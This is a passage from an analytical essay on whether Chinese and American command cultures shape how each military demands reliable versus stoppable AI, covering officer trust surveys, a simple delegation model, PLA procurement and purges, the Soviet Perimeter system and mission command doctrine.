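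Both conclusions also depend on delegation continuing. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* raises the possibility that new technology will encourage political and strategic leaders to override lower commanders, which would end mission command.

### What American officers trust

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the U.S. Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges to test what makes them trust military AI. The US military will draw its generals and admirals from the ranks of these officers. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) describes a conjoint experiment, in which people rate invented options that differ in many features at once, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI technology that the Army uses in a large war against a peer enemy. The descriptions varied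 at random in nine features, including the machine's autonomy, its precision and the casualties it causes. *Trust but verify*, Lushenko's summary for the Modern War Institute, reports that nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, which produced more than 800 ratings.

Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust):

| Change in the AI technology | Average effect on trust |
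|---|---|
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| The highest level of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |

These officers, whose services teach them to delegate, trusted machines less when they acted alone. For strikes, full autonomy lowered trust by 0.12. This is some evidence against the idea that officers who delegate are relaxed about autonomy, but it isn't decisive, because average trust in fully autonomous systems was still 0.59, above the middle of the scale. Officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, which scored 0.68, so they weren't asking for as much human control as possible.

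The effect of precision fits the second conclusion better. As a rough estimate, if the effects simply add up, these officers would on average accept the loss of human involvement under full autonomy (−0.09) in return for a move from moderate to maximum precision (+0.11), but not for a move from medium to high usefulness (+0.05). That resembles the preference for reliability over governability that the "different kind" version predicts. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable". However, accuracy isn't quite what the isolated lieutenant needs, because a system that is right 95% of the time may still give no clue about when it will be wrong.

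Command culture may have nothing to do with these preferences. Lushenko cites earlier surveys in which American civilians, most of whom have probably never heard of mission command, also preferred AI that was more accurate and less autonomous. To test the argument, researchers would have to extend Lushenko's experiment by putting the same questions to officers of a centralized army, ideally the PLA, and by varying whether the radio works and who takes the blame.

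*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports a second experiment, run in the same month at the same colleges. Lushenko randomly assigned officers a scenario in which AI served either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight, or a baseline scenario that specified neither. Trust in strategic AI was 18.8% lower than the baseline under machine oversight and 10.5% lower under human oversight, but only the first result held up in both of his statistical tests. Support for battlefield AI under machine oversight was about 6.5% above the baseline, and officers supported this use significantly more than they trusted it.

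This is the best survey evidence for the first conclusion, because the officers backed machine autonomy at the level where mission command gives juniors the most freedom. But Lushenko attributes their support to the speed they expect from autonomy, and suggests that they may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare their services have already chosen. Officers in a centralized army could support autonomy for the same reasons.

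Cadets are the group closest to the lieutenant in the example. In November 2023 Lushenko repeated the conjoint experiment with nearly 500 members of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially when those systems contributed most to the mission. If junior leaders need predictable machines, these cadets don't seem to recognize this yet, perhaps because none of them has had to answer for a machine's mistake. They may still want people in charge. Hepworth and colleagues cite Lushenko and Sparrow's *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024) for the finding that cadets would rather deploy in teams where people direct machines than the reverse.

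### The Coming Wave

The officers' support comes from a hope of speed, which rests on the belief that forces decide faster when lower-level commanders make the decisions. Louis Fuka, a wargame designer and former U.S. Army artillery officer, defends that belief in War on the Rocks' *The Coming Wave* (2025). The article takes its title from a commercial Chinese wargame with scenarios for an invasion of Taiwan and a war in Korea. The game's designer, Zhou Tianze, based it on "multi-domain precision warfare", the PLA's core operational concept. Under this concept, a network of sensors finds the weak points in an enemy's system, and land, sea and air forces strike them together.

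In the game, every unit is primarily a sensor. A large Chinese Type 055 destroyer can make no more strikes than an American Constellation-class frigate, but it can detect ships from farther away. Ground units with poor networks can barely maneuver, however many guns they have, so Taiwan's less modern units can do little. Fuka thinks this reveals a blind spot, because real units with poor links could keep acting on their commander's intent and would react sooner than Chinese planners expect. Senior Chinese officers would then have to step in, which would slow their own side. He suggests that US planners experiment with giving forward brigade commanders authority over joint strike forces that a higher headquarters would normally control.

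Fuka reports no games in which the delegating side won. He infers the Chinese weakness from what the rules leave out, but a designer may leave something out only to keep a game playable. He proposes rewriting the rules to reward mission command and comparing the results, but those results would depend on how much the new rules rewarded it. Fuka treats the game as a guide to how some Chinese planners and academics think, not as proof of PLA doctrine. It has some value as a guide because teams from Chinese military schools take part in national wargaming competitions.

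His historical evidence is about people. On Omaha Beach in 1944, disorganized soldiers formed assault groups and broke through the defenses, often without orders from anyone above a company officer. They could look around and see what needed doing, an ability that a machine's designers have to replace with specifications and limits. Faster human decisions also wouldn't prove that an army should let its machines decide. Software can speed up a centralized army too, by carrying reports up and orders down more quickly, and the PLA could gain some of that speed without giving its lieutenants more authority.

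## When a leader who distrusts officers will trust a machine

A leader who wants faster decisions at the front but doesn't trust his officers to make them can improve the links to headquarters or give some decisions to machines. According to the substitution thesis, Chinese leaders will choose machines. This contradicts the argument that a party suspicious of its officers must be even more suspicious of software. Either could be right, depending on how often an officer or a machine would misbehave, how much damage that would do, and whether anyone could stop it in time.

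### A simple model of delegation

Economists have long studied how much a principal should leave to an agent. Bengt Holmström found that when a principal lets a better-informed agent choose freely within limits, those limits should widen as their interests converge. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), separated the right to make a decision from real control over it, which often passes to whoever knows more. A boss who hands over the right to decide gets more initiative from a subordinate but can no longer overrule a bad choice. Peter Feaver applied similar reasoning to armies in *Armed Servants* (2003). Civilian leaders choose how closely to watch their officers, and officers are more willing to do what civilians want when they expect to be punished for doing otherwise.

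Reward and punishment are important in that literature, but they have no effect on a machine, so a much simpler model is enough. The model below and its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose an air-defense battery has to decide whether to fire at an approaching aircraft. A timely decision is worth v to the leader. If headquarters makes every decision, the battery does nothing when it loses contact, which happens with probability q. Central control is therefore worth (1 − q)v on average. A machine at the battery always decides in time, but with probability p it misbehaves, for instance by firing at an airliner. The leader then loses L unless someone stops the machine first, which happens with probability g. The machine is therefore worth v − p(1 − g)L on average. It is reliable if p is low and governable if g is high.

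The leader should delegate to the machine if it is worth at least as much as central control:

v − p(1 − g)L ≥ (1 − q)v

Rearranging this gives the lowest g that the leader should accept:

g ≥ 1 − qv/(pL)

Let v = 10, q = 0.4 and p = 0.05. If L, the loss from misbehavior, is 100, the leader should accept any machine that people can stop at least 20% of the time. If L is 400, they must be able to stop it at least 80% of the time. L may well be larger for a leadership that regards the first shot of a war as a political decision, and this is the best argument for the "more control" version of the claim. But L also depends on the weapon and the crisis. It is much larger for an American president worried about a nuclear-armed bomber than for a Chinese general worried about a supply drone.

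Making a machine easier to stop is worth nothing to the leader if g stays below the minimum. When L is 400, central control is worth 6, a machine that people can stop 30% of the time is worth −4, and one that they can stop half the time is worth 0. The leader would use neither machine, so he gains nothing if an engineer improves the first into the second. He would do better to spend money on protected communications instead. Reducing the chance of lost contact from 40% to 30% raises the value of central control from 6 to 7. It also raises the minimum g from 80% to 85%, which makes the machine even harder to justify.

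Once g is above the minimum, the worried leader has more reason to pay for further increases. Each additional 10 percentage points are worth 2 to him, but only 0.5 to a leader whose L is 100. Low spending on shut-off devices could therefore mean either that the PLA doesn't care much about control, or that it wants so much control that it hasn't yet delegated anything important to a machine. To tell which, we need to know whether the PLA is using autonomous weapons anyway. If it fields them with weak controls, it is probably not very worried.

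A leader can also make up for a weak off switch with better testing. With L at 400 and g at only 60%, the machine becomes acceptable once p falls from 0.05 to 0.025. Two armies with the same command culture and the same fear of accidents might therefore buy different kinds of control because testing is cheaper for one and radios are cheaper for the other.

### Adding a distrusted officer

Suppose the leader can also choose an officer. The leader thinks this officer will misbehave 10% of the time, whether from incompetence or disloyalty, and that others would stop him in half of those cases. If L is 400, the officer is worth 10 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 400, or −10, while a machine with p = 0.05 and g = 0.6 is worth 2.

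| Who decides | Contact fails 40% of the time | Contact fails 80% of the time | Contact always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Distrusted officer | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Machine | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The machine does better than the officer in every column, but the leader should still keep decisions at headquarters unless contact fails more than 80% of the time. A leader who distrusts his officers will therefore automate only if he also expects to lose contact or has a machine good enough to compete with headquarters.

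The table also helps settle the dispute over whether distrust of officers carries over to machines. L applies to both, so it affects whether either is good enough but not which is better. A leader who refuses to delegate because any mistake would be a disaster will refuse the machine for the same reason, as Kania expected. A leader who refuses because he thinks his officers are unusually bad has no such reason to refuse the machine, and he may prefer it. Either belief could lead to a rule that no battery may fire without permission, so knowing that an army centralizes isn't enough to predict how it will treat AI.

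The machine's advantage when contact fails depends on what can stop it. If only headquarters can, and the stop signal uses the same link as the orders, g can't be higher than the chance that the link works. The machine then beats headquarters only if pL is less than v. With L at 400, pL is 20 and v is 10, so the leader should never delegate to this machine, however often the link fails. When contact is certain to fail, the machine is worth −10, no more than the officer. A leader who wants machines because he expects jamming therefore needs them to stop themselves or be stopped by someone nearby, who may be the officer he didn't trust.

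These figures are averages, so they leave out the risk that every copy of a program will fail at the same time. The leader also has years of experience with officers but may only be able to guess p for a new machine. Either problem could make a cautious leader prefer the officer even when the machine looks better on average.

### The evidence for substitution

Three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are responsible for much of the substitution thesis's current prominence. In *China's AI Arsenal*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026) write that China's leaders "do not trust the PLA's chain of command" and worry that a fast-moving conflict will overwhelm it. The researchers think AI decision-support systems, which analyze information and help commanders choose what to do, could partly make up for the PLA's limited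 battlefield experience. They write that the PLA "may be tempted" to use these systems as alternatives to weak and inexperienced officers.

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) draw on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 to attract bids from Chinese companies. They found the requests using keywords and a language model, then read a large subset themselves. Several requests were for software to predict world events from news and social media. At least one was for help with operational planning in response to "major international and domestic events". Another was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles.

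The requests are good evidence that the PLA is experimenting widely, but much weaker evidence of what it uses. Most had small budgets, and many allowed only three to six months for the work, which suggests the projects were prototypes. The researchers found no requests for major weapons, had no access to classified requests, and couldn't tell which projects had succeeded. They chose not to count requests by technique or military task because many were vague or covered several tasks. We therefore don't know what share were for decision support, or whether that share grew as the purges of senior officers accelerated.

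The requests also don't include the PLA's reasons for wanting decision support. Probasco and colleagues suggest that it may be because the PLA doesn't trust its officers' decision-making, but they cite a December 2024 essay by Bresnick, not a procurement document. The explanation is plausible, given the PLA's public complaints about its officers, such as the "five incapables". But an army that trusted its officers completely might still want help with more satellite images than people could look at, and the United States is buying similar software. In the Foreign Affairs essay, the researchers compare some of the Chinese requests to the Pentagon's project to connect sensors and command centers across its services, and they mention Maven Smart System, an American program for targeting and battlefield awareness.

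The thesis is also mainly about officers' competence, because software that predicts the enemy's next move would help a disloyal colonel as much as a loyal one. If Xi's main worry is betrayal, decision support helps him only by letting headquarters manage without the colonel. The system for controlling 80 aircraft could do this, but it would do so by strengthening central control, and it would still depend on the link.

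If the PLA does use AI to make up for weak officers, governability will be a problem, because a commander who can't assess a battle is poorly placed to notice when a program has assessed it badly. In the model, replacing good supervisors with weak ones lowers g, so the machine needs a lower p to be acceptable. The PLA should therefore demand more reliable AI. This complicates the "different kind" version of the claim, under which that demand should come mainly from US forces.

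Bresnick wrote in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, an article for the online journal of the think tank CEPA, that centralized decision-making may also inhibit the PLA's use of decision-support systems. A program that produces a recommendation in ten seconds saves little time if an officer must wait an hour for permission to follow it. The army with the strongest motive to substitute AI for its officers may therefore gain less from the technology than an army that lets officers act on AI recommendations.

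AI could also help leaders keep their officers instead of replacing them. One request in the CSET collection was for software that would score people's risk based on the dangerous websites they had registered on and watch for risky apps. The researchers couldn't tell whether these people were PLA personnel. Suppose such surveillance raised the chance of stopping the distrusted officer in the model from 50% to 90%. He would then be worth 6 instead of −10, which is better than the machine and as good as headquarters when contact fails 40% of the time. A party that already keeps files on its officers might find it easier to use AI this way than to trust an autonomous weapon.

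### The purges and the empty commission

The purges are the clearest evidence that Xi distrusts his senior officers. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) counts 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022. Another 65 were missing from events they should have attended or showed other signs of trouble. The two groups include 41 of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or became one later. Xi had promoted many of them himself. The Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based nuclear missiles, suffered most, and all four of its past commanders were purged.

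The Central Military Commission has lost five of the six generals who served on it with Xi in 2022. On January 24, 2026, the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, its senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the Joint Staff Department and was responsible for operational planning. That left Xi and Zhang Shengmin. Taylor Fravel, a scholar of the Chinese military, describes Zhang Shengmin in *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* as a political commissar who has worked mostly on discipline and personnel, not operations or training.

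The party could have filled the commission's empty seats when its Central Committee met in Beijing from October 26 to 29, 2026, but it did not. In *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee*, published by Xinhua (2026), the committee credited the leadership with removing serious hidden dangers from the military. The only promotion went to Zhang Shengmin, who joined the Politburo, as IANS reported in *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026). The meeting also confirmed the expulsion of 33 people from the party, including Zhang Youxia. Zhang Shengmin was still the commission's only member besides Xi, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

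Xi has started to rebuild the leadership below the commission. In February 2026, Lin and colleagues could confirm permanent holders for only 11 of 52 key posts. Acting officers held another 23, 12 appeared to be vacant, and they had no information on the other six. CNA reported in *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) that new full generals had taken over some important commands by August, but many other posts still seemed to have acting or unconfirmed officers.

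In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Jaehwan Lim (2026), a political scientist at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, sees the purges as a sign that Xi distrusts his commanders and the investment in AI as a sign that he hopes machines can compensate for losing them. Lim wrote in August that a single Central Committee meeting could fill the commission, and that Xi's failure to do so suggested he could live with the vacancies. The autumn meeting fits that view. But the vacancies don't show that Xi expects AI to do the missing commanders' work, because he may be waiting for the party congress due in 2027, when he will have many senior posts to fill anyway.

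The timing is also weak evidence that the purges and the pursuit of AI are connected. The PLA was already pursuing AI when Kania wrote about it in 2017, years before the current purges. The requests that CSET collected date from 2023 and 2024, when the purges were under way but had not peaked. Xi could also have different reasons for each policy. The PLA's newspaper accused Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli of undermining the chairman's authority and the party's leadership of the army, which is a complaint about loyalty, while CSET's researchers see decision support mainly as a remedy for inexperience. The purges could connect the two by removing experienced officers, but then Xi would be using AI to repair damage he caused rather than to do without officers.

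The extent of the damage is uncertain. Lin and colleagues found little disruption to routine operations, and Chinese military activity around Taiwan, Japan and the South China Sea increased in 2025. Complicated operations seem to have suffered more. In 2024 the PLA took three or four days to launch a large exercise after something in Taiwan displeased Beijing. In 2025 it took 19 days in one case and 12 in another. Exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six, and none of the six involved more than one service. If Xi wanted AI to replace what he had lost, he would probably want it for joint planning, where errors are hard to spot and good training data are scarce.

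### False reports as training data

Decision-support software can be no better than the information it receives, and the purges may make that information worse. Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to report what the leadership wants to hear. A brigade commander might report that 90% of his vehicles are ready to move when the real figure is 60%. A planning program that accepted his figure would then recommend an operation the brigade couldn't carry out. Xi would see a precise recommendation from a computer and might trust it more than he would have trusted the commander.

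Misreporting is worse when the reports feed software, because software can hide where an error came from. A general who hears an implausible figure from a colonel can question him about it, or remember that the colonel has exaggerated before. Once a program has combined that figure with thousands of others, it may be very hard to trace. If engineers also train the program on fabricated exercise results, it may predict that plans will work when they won't.

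Some evidence supports the first step in the argument. Lim cites disciplinary rules from late 2025 in which the Central Military Commission warned units not to fake their readiness for war or invent training results, presumably because some had done so. But Lim cites no documented case in which a false report misled a Chinese military AI system. Armies also exaggerated their readiness long before these generals were purged, and the commission's warning doesn't show whether the purges made false reporting more common.

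The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* made an earlier version of the argument in 2025. It deals with intelligence officers who filter out bad news before it reaches Xi, and it treats AI as a substitute for the combat experience the PLA has lacked since its 1979 war with Vietnam, not for officers whom Xi distrusts. On this account, filtered intelligence could make the party overconfident about a war over Taiwan even if it fully trusted its generals. Honest reports wouldn't solve the whole problem. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul note that the PLA lacks much of the data it would need, such as the radar signatures of foreign weapons, and that an enemy could plant false information in the public sources that some of the requested systems use.

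Lim limits his objection to systems that depend on human reporting, such as tools that use readiness assessments, logistics data or personnel records. It largely doesn't apply to systems that depend mainly on sensors, such as target recognition, other computer vision, and software that tracks submarines, because an inflated readiness report doesn't change the data a sonar collects. This matters for the substitution thesis because the systems that would do a staff officer's work, rather than a lookout's, are the ones his objection covers.

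A leader deciding whether to trust even a sensor-fed system depends on people to test it and report the results. If the earlier machine with g = 0.6 and L = 400 has a true p of 0.05, but a nervous program manager reports 0.02, the leader will think it is worth 6.8 and choose it over headquarters, which is worth 6. The machine is actually worth only 2. The PLA has reason to worry about false reports like this. Lin and colleagues describe an investigation into corrupt procurement in the Rocket Force going back to its creation in 2015, and similar problems in the navy. If a leader can't trust what people tell him about missiles, their reports about software may be unreliable too.

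The leader could respond by demanding independent tests, or by collecting more information without his officers' help. Sensors on vehicles could report fuel and breakdowns directly, and satellites could count the trucks leaving a base during an exercise. Distrust would then increase the demand for AI that watches the PLA itself. But if he can't verify the machine's reliability at all, he could sensibly insist on an off switch that he can test himself. Corrupted data could therefore shift the PLA's demand back toward governability, as the "different kind" version predicts.

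### The Soviet Perimeter system

The idea that distrustful rulers will prefer machines predates the current purges and comes partly from nuclear strategy. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green thought that autocrats might find it attractive to automate parts of their nuclear forces because this would reduce their dependence on people whose loyalty they doubted. They also expected automation to appeal to governments that feared losing the ability to retaliate after a first strike. The two motives are easy to confuse because a government can have both.

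The Soviet Union had political officers in its armed forces, and by the early 1980s its leaders feared that American missiles could kill them before they could order a response. David Hoffman recounts in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet designers considered a system that would have retaliated without any human decision. The Soviet leadership didn't adopt it, and Perimeter, the system that went on duty in 1985, kept people in the process.

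Perimeter did nothing until leaders activated it in a crisis. It then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and checked whether it still had contact with the military leadership. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, the decision passed to a small group of duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting the launch order to the surviving missiles.

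In the model's terms, central control was worth almost nothing after a successful strike on Moscow, because contact would almost certainly have failed. A mistake would have meant nuclear war. Nobody could recall the missiles after launch, so g was then almost zero and the designers had to make p extremely small. They required several conditions to hold at once and left the last step to human beings.

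Perimeter is evidence against a simple version of the substitution thesis. The Soviet party had good reason to worry about its officers and had to plan for a nearly certain loss of contact, but it still preferred to leave the final decision to a few of them rather than to a machine. Perimeter does support the narrower idea that fear of losing contact leads to automation, since it automated much of what came before that decision. But the United States also feared a decapitating strike. From 1961 to 1990 it kept a command plane in the air around the clock, with a general aboard who could take over its nuclear forces, and it had rockets that could broadcast launch orders. Soviet distrust of officers is therefore not the only possible explanation for Perimeter, and may not be the main one.

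The case is less informative about drones and decision support. Soviet computers of the 1980s were crude, and the leadership might have accepted full automation if it had believed the machine would make fewer mistakes than the men in the bunker. A mistaken nuclear launch is also so much worse than a lost drone that a government could sensibly insist on officers for nuclear launches while letting a machine control drones.

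## Whether the two forces command as the argument assumes

The argument about AI depends on the two forces commanding differently in practice, but the usual contrast between them is exaggerated on both sides. RAND's *Command and Control in U.S. Naval Competition with China* (2020) describes mission command as a centuries-old pillar of US Navy culture and the PLA Navy's way of commanding as a reflection of the Communist Party. American command at sea and in the air has been much more centralized than that description suggests. Chinese officers now argue in print for delegation, although it is hard to tell how many PLA units practice it.

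### Chinese officers on mission command

In 2022 *China Military Science* published an article by four PLA officers on foreign theories of mission command. The journal belongs to the Academy of Military Sciences, which advises the Central Military Commission directly. One of the officers was an assistant chief of staff in an army formation, and the other three worked at military colleges. Larry Wortzel, a retired U.S. Army colonel who has studied the PLA's political commissars for decades, describes their argument in *The PLA and Mission Command* (2024).

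The four officers divided the U.S. Army's use of mission command into stages, starting with 1905 regulations that told commanders to leave the method to subordinates. Later stages began with a 1982 manual that stressed initiative and commander's intent, a 2003 manual on mission command, and two more detailed publications after that. The officers thought mission command let Western armies benefit from the spirit and initiative of their junior leaders, and they implied that the PLA should study and perhaps adopt it.

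The article on mission command in the PLA's main doctrinal journal quoted Engels on will and bravery, Mao on war as a contest of skill between commanders, and Xi on the need for initiative. It also argued that mission command showed confidence in Marxist reasoning. Wortzel interprets the quotations as protection against the charge of praising a Western method. If he is right, the subject was politically risky in 2022, but not risky enough for the journal to refuse the article.

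Wortzel nevertheless thinks that mission command is close to impossible in a party army. He points to the commissars' power over commanders, to study sessions that isolate people who don't adopt the party's view, and to sessions in which members confess their mistakes. Officers who have learned never to deviate from the party line are unlikely to improvise in battle. According to Wortzel, Xi means new weapons and technology when he calls for innovation. Wortzel expects PLA soldiers to follow central orders more closely as automated systems take over more decisions, which is a version of the substitution thesis.

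Part of this case is an argument from silence. Wortzel notes that in a 2013 speech to political commissars, Xi did not urge officers to use their initiative, but a meeting about party building is an unlikely place for tactical advice. The argument also conflates political obedience with tactical obedience, though a party can insist on deciding who rules China and still let a captain choose which bridge to cross.

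The PLA's own history suggests that party control can exist without centralized command. Small Wars Journal's *Technology vs Mission Command* (2026), by two U.S. Army lieutenants, Brandon Tran and Gerui Zhang, describes how the PLA fought Japan, the Chinese Nationalists and the United Nations forces in Korea. Its soldiers were used to limited guidance and improvised within a few simple tactical principles, although they had political commissars at the time. The German army also practiced mission command under Hitler, who apparently resented it. Wortzel notes that the Nazi propaganda companies embedded in German units apparently didn't interfere with commanders' operational decisions, which makes Germany a weaker precedent for an army with commissars.

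These cases suggest that ideology matters less than procedure. A colonel who believes everything the party teaches can still act quickly if he has the authority. If he must first win a committee vote, he can act quickly only by invoking the PLA's emergency rule and answering to the committee afterwards.

### RAND's three futures

RAND's *Mission Command with Chinese Characteristics* (2025) draws on a much wider range of Chinese military writings. It defines mission command as delegating some decisions to subordinates who act within "preset, broad guidelines". This standard is looser than the U.S. Army's, which also expects subordinates to depart from a plan that no longer fits. The PLA could therefore meet RAND's definition without expecting its officers to depart from such a plan.

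According to Defense News, the researchers see mission command appearing in selected units, such as special operations forces and warships in distant waters. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, one of the researchers, told the outlet that some units were trying it in exercises, but that it was unclear how far it had spread. The choice of units makes sense, because they may be out of contact when they have to make decisions. For the same reason, we can learn little from these experiments about an ordinary brigade with a fiber-optic link to headquarters.

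Even the special forces may not have changed much. *Chinese Special Operations in a Large-Scale Island Landing* (2022), a US study of how these forces might support an invasion of Taiwan, lists the PLA's "penchant for centralized command" among the problems they still had to overcome. The PLA may have loosened its control in the three years between the two studies. It may also delegate authority in exercises but take it back in a war over Taiwan, when a mistake would matter more.

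Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues describe three ways in which the PLA could develop. In the first, Beijing concludes that centralized command no longer works and trusts its officers with more authority. The PLA then decides faster and can keep fighting after an enemy attacks its headquarters, which would make a traditional American tactic less effective. In the second, senior leaders embrace mission command, but mid-level commanders do not trust their subordinates. Some units do well, while others exceed their authority and make the PLA less predictable in a crisis. In the third, the party puts political control first, officers resist delegation, and the PLA continues to make slow, poor decisions.

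The researchers forecast uneven and incomplete adoption, which is closest to the second future. They add that even if the PLA fully embraced mission command, it would still have two leaders in each unit and a habit of micromanagement. Frontline units might then have autonomy in name only.

The researchers also expect more skip-echelon command, in which a headquarters bypasses intermediate levels and gives orders directly to a unit. For example, a theater headquarters could order a missile battery to move without going through the battery's brigade, whose commander may learn of the move later. RAND's summary associates the practice with the second future, in which commanders don't trust the intermediate levels, while Defense News associates it with the third, in which political leaders want tighter control.

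The practice fits both futures because it makes the battery rely less on its brigade and more on the theater headquarters. An observer who saw only a small unit acting without its brigade's orders could easily mistake this for mission command. If jamming cuts off contact, a battery under mission command can continue, but one that takes its orders directly from the theater may be worse off than if they had come through the brigade, because its brigade commander no longer knows the plan.

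Skip-echelon command is also the Chinese habit that would carry over most directly to AI. A headquarters that bypasses a brigade to direct a battery would probably want to direct the brigade's drones too. To do that, it would need a control channel that bypassed the officers nearest the fight, as the "different kind" version of the claim predicts. But it wouldn't necessarily spend more on control overall, because this channel might replace one that the brigade would otherwise have had.

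Beauchamp-Mustafaga told Defense News that Chinese advocates of mission command would say Beijing can have both decentralized execution and strong party control "when it matters". Aside from the party's role, this resembles "centralized control and decentralized execution", which the US Air Force treated as a fundamental principle until 2021.

### Delegation within central command

Elsa Kania's later research supports the view that the PLA can combine the two. In 2018 she argued that the PLA's centralized culture might make it wary of autonomous weapons, but her Harvard dissertation, *China's Command Revolution*, challenges the common expectation that a party army must command rigidly. It traces changes in the PLA's command concepts, organization, political work, technology and officer training, using Chinese textbooks and journals and examples from past and current operations. Kania finds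 that Chinese leaders have tended to adjust how tightly they command according to the domain and the level of war, weighing the risks of autonomy against its benefits.

If political culture fixes how the PLA commands, as Wortzel argues, the PLA should demand tight control over every AI system, from a nuclear warning network to a supply drone. If leaders weigh risks case by case, as Kania argues, they should insist on control where a mistake could start a war and relax it where a mistake would only destroy a truck. The U.S. Army tells its commanders to weigh risk in the same way when deciding how much to delegate. Command culture therefore has a smaller role in Kania's account. It might affect how large Chinese leaders think the risks are, but not whether they weigh them.

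*Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) applies the finding to the PLA's five theater commands, the joint headquarters that would run a war in each region. The PLA centralizes command at the strategic level and for joint operations, but also wants frontline commanders to use "subjective initiative" when a battle becomes confused. The theater commands appear to be training for a mixture of the two. Kania thinks a decade of realistic exercises against specialized opposing units has improved Chinese commanders, though PLA writers still say the army hasn't fully overcome the "five incapables".

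The PLA's newspaper, PLA Daily, has continued to promote delegation during the purges. Tang's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* examines two of its articles, from February 2025 and June 2026, on how units turn a superior's intent into results. Under the scheme they describe, higher headquarters would set general requirements, and the unit carrying out the operation would choose the tactics. Frontline commanders would break the objective down into lists of tasks and measures of success, and regulations would define which decisions these commanders could make on the spot.

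Tang had reason to expect the opposite, because in other discussions in 2025 PLA writers put more emphasis on getting approval from above before changing a plan. The articles on execution show that at least some people in the PLA still wanted more freedom for frontline commanders while Xi was removing their superiors. But Tang also notes that the articles describe what the PLA needs and report no clear progress toward it. Their publication is itself some evidence that the PLA did not already delegate well.

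The same balance appears in a PLA Daily article of October 18, 2026, which promotes "flexible command" (柔性指挥) as an answer to the faster pace of intelligentized war. The article calls for command posts that can survive damage, forces that can regroup, and quicker procedures. It also proposes "dynamic authorization", which apparently means that superiors would change what subordinates may decide as the situation changes. All of this would take place "on the premise of" centralized, unified command.

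Under American mission command, a U.S. Army captain who loses contact has a standing duty to act within the commander's intent. A Chinese captain under dynamic authorization would have whatever authority his superiors had last given him. He could act as freely as the American if they had extended that authority before the enemy cut the link, but otherwise he might have to wait. The usefulness of dynamic authorization when communications are jammed therefore depends on how much authority the PLA delegates beforehand.

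In *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* (2025), Christian Wirth of the German research institute SWP writes that PLA doctrine prescribes mission command, but that officers protect themselves by passing responsibility upward. He blames Xi's concentration of power and insistence on party discipline. Wortzel, by contrast, sees no formal acceptance of mission command in the PLA. Outsiders can't easily settle which of them is right about doctrine, since the PLA has not published the trial outline for joint operations that it put into force in November 2020. But the two present similar evidence about how officers behave. Even if doctrine lets officers decide for themselves, that permission is of little use if they expect to be punished for wrong decisions.

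### Why the US Navy and Air Force adopted mission command

The argument's description of American command fits the U.S. Army and Marine Corps best. Both adopted mission command as part of reforms after Vietnam, and the Army valued it more after fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Navy and the Air Force, which would do much of the fighting in a war with China over Taiwan, didn't formally adopt it until 2020 and 2021. Kikuchi explains why they took so long.

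The Air Force centralized control of its aircraft partly because of the defeat at Kasserine Pass, in Tunisia, in 1943. American commanders blamed the defeat in part on dividing aircraft among ground commanders. Airmen concluded that one of their own officers should control all the aircraft in a theater and send them where they were needed most. That officer now works through an air operations center, which issues a detailed air tasking order assigning flights to targets and missions.

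The Navy had an older tradition of independent captains but didn't always follow it. In January 1941 Admiral Ernest King complained that officers throughout the Navy were telling subordinates how to do things as well as what to do. During the Cold War, the Navy introduced a command system for its carrier groups in which superiors were supposed to stay silent unless they objected to something. Two critics wrote in 2016 that it had become a tool for close supervision, with staffs at higher headquarters sending ships "rudder and engine orders" over chat.

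Both services changed course because they expected China or Russia to attack their communications. An air operations center is a fixed building that a long-range missile can hit, and without it aircrews across an entire theater might not know what to do. General Michael Hostage, who led the Air Force's Air Combat Command, argued in 2014 that centralized control had seemed to work in Iraq and Afghanistan because nobody there had interfered with American networks. He proposed letting lower headquarters and command planes run the air war when they lost contact with the center. The Air Force made this part of its basic doctrine in April 2021.

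The services were also planning to spread their forces out. Since 2013 Air Force units in the Pacific had practiced sending four F-22 fighters and one transport plane to a distant base and getting the fighters ready to fly again within 24 hours. From 2015 Navy leaders proposed sending small groups of warships away from the aircraft carriers to hunt enemy ships. Officers pointed out that scattered forces would need commanders who could decide for themselves. The Navy made mission command its preferred approach in its main doctrine of April 2020.

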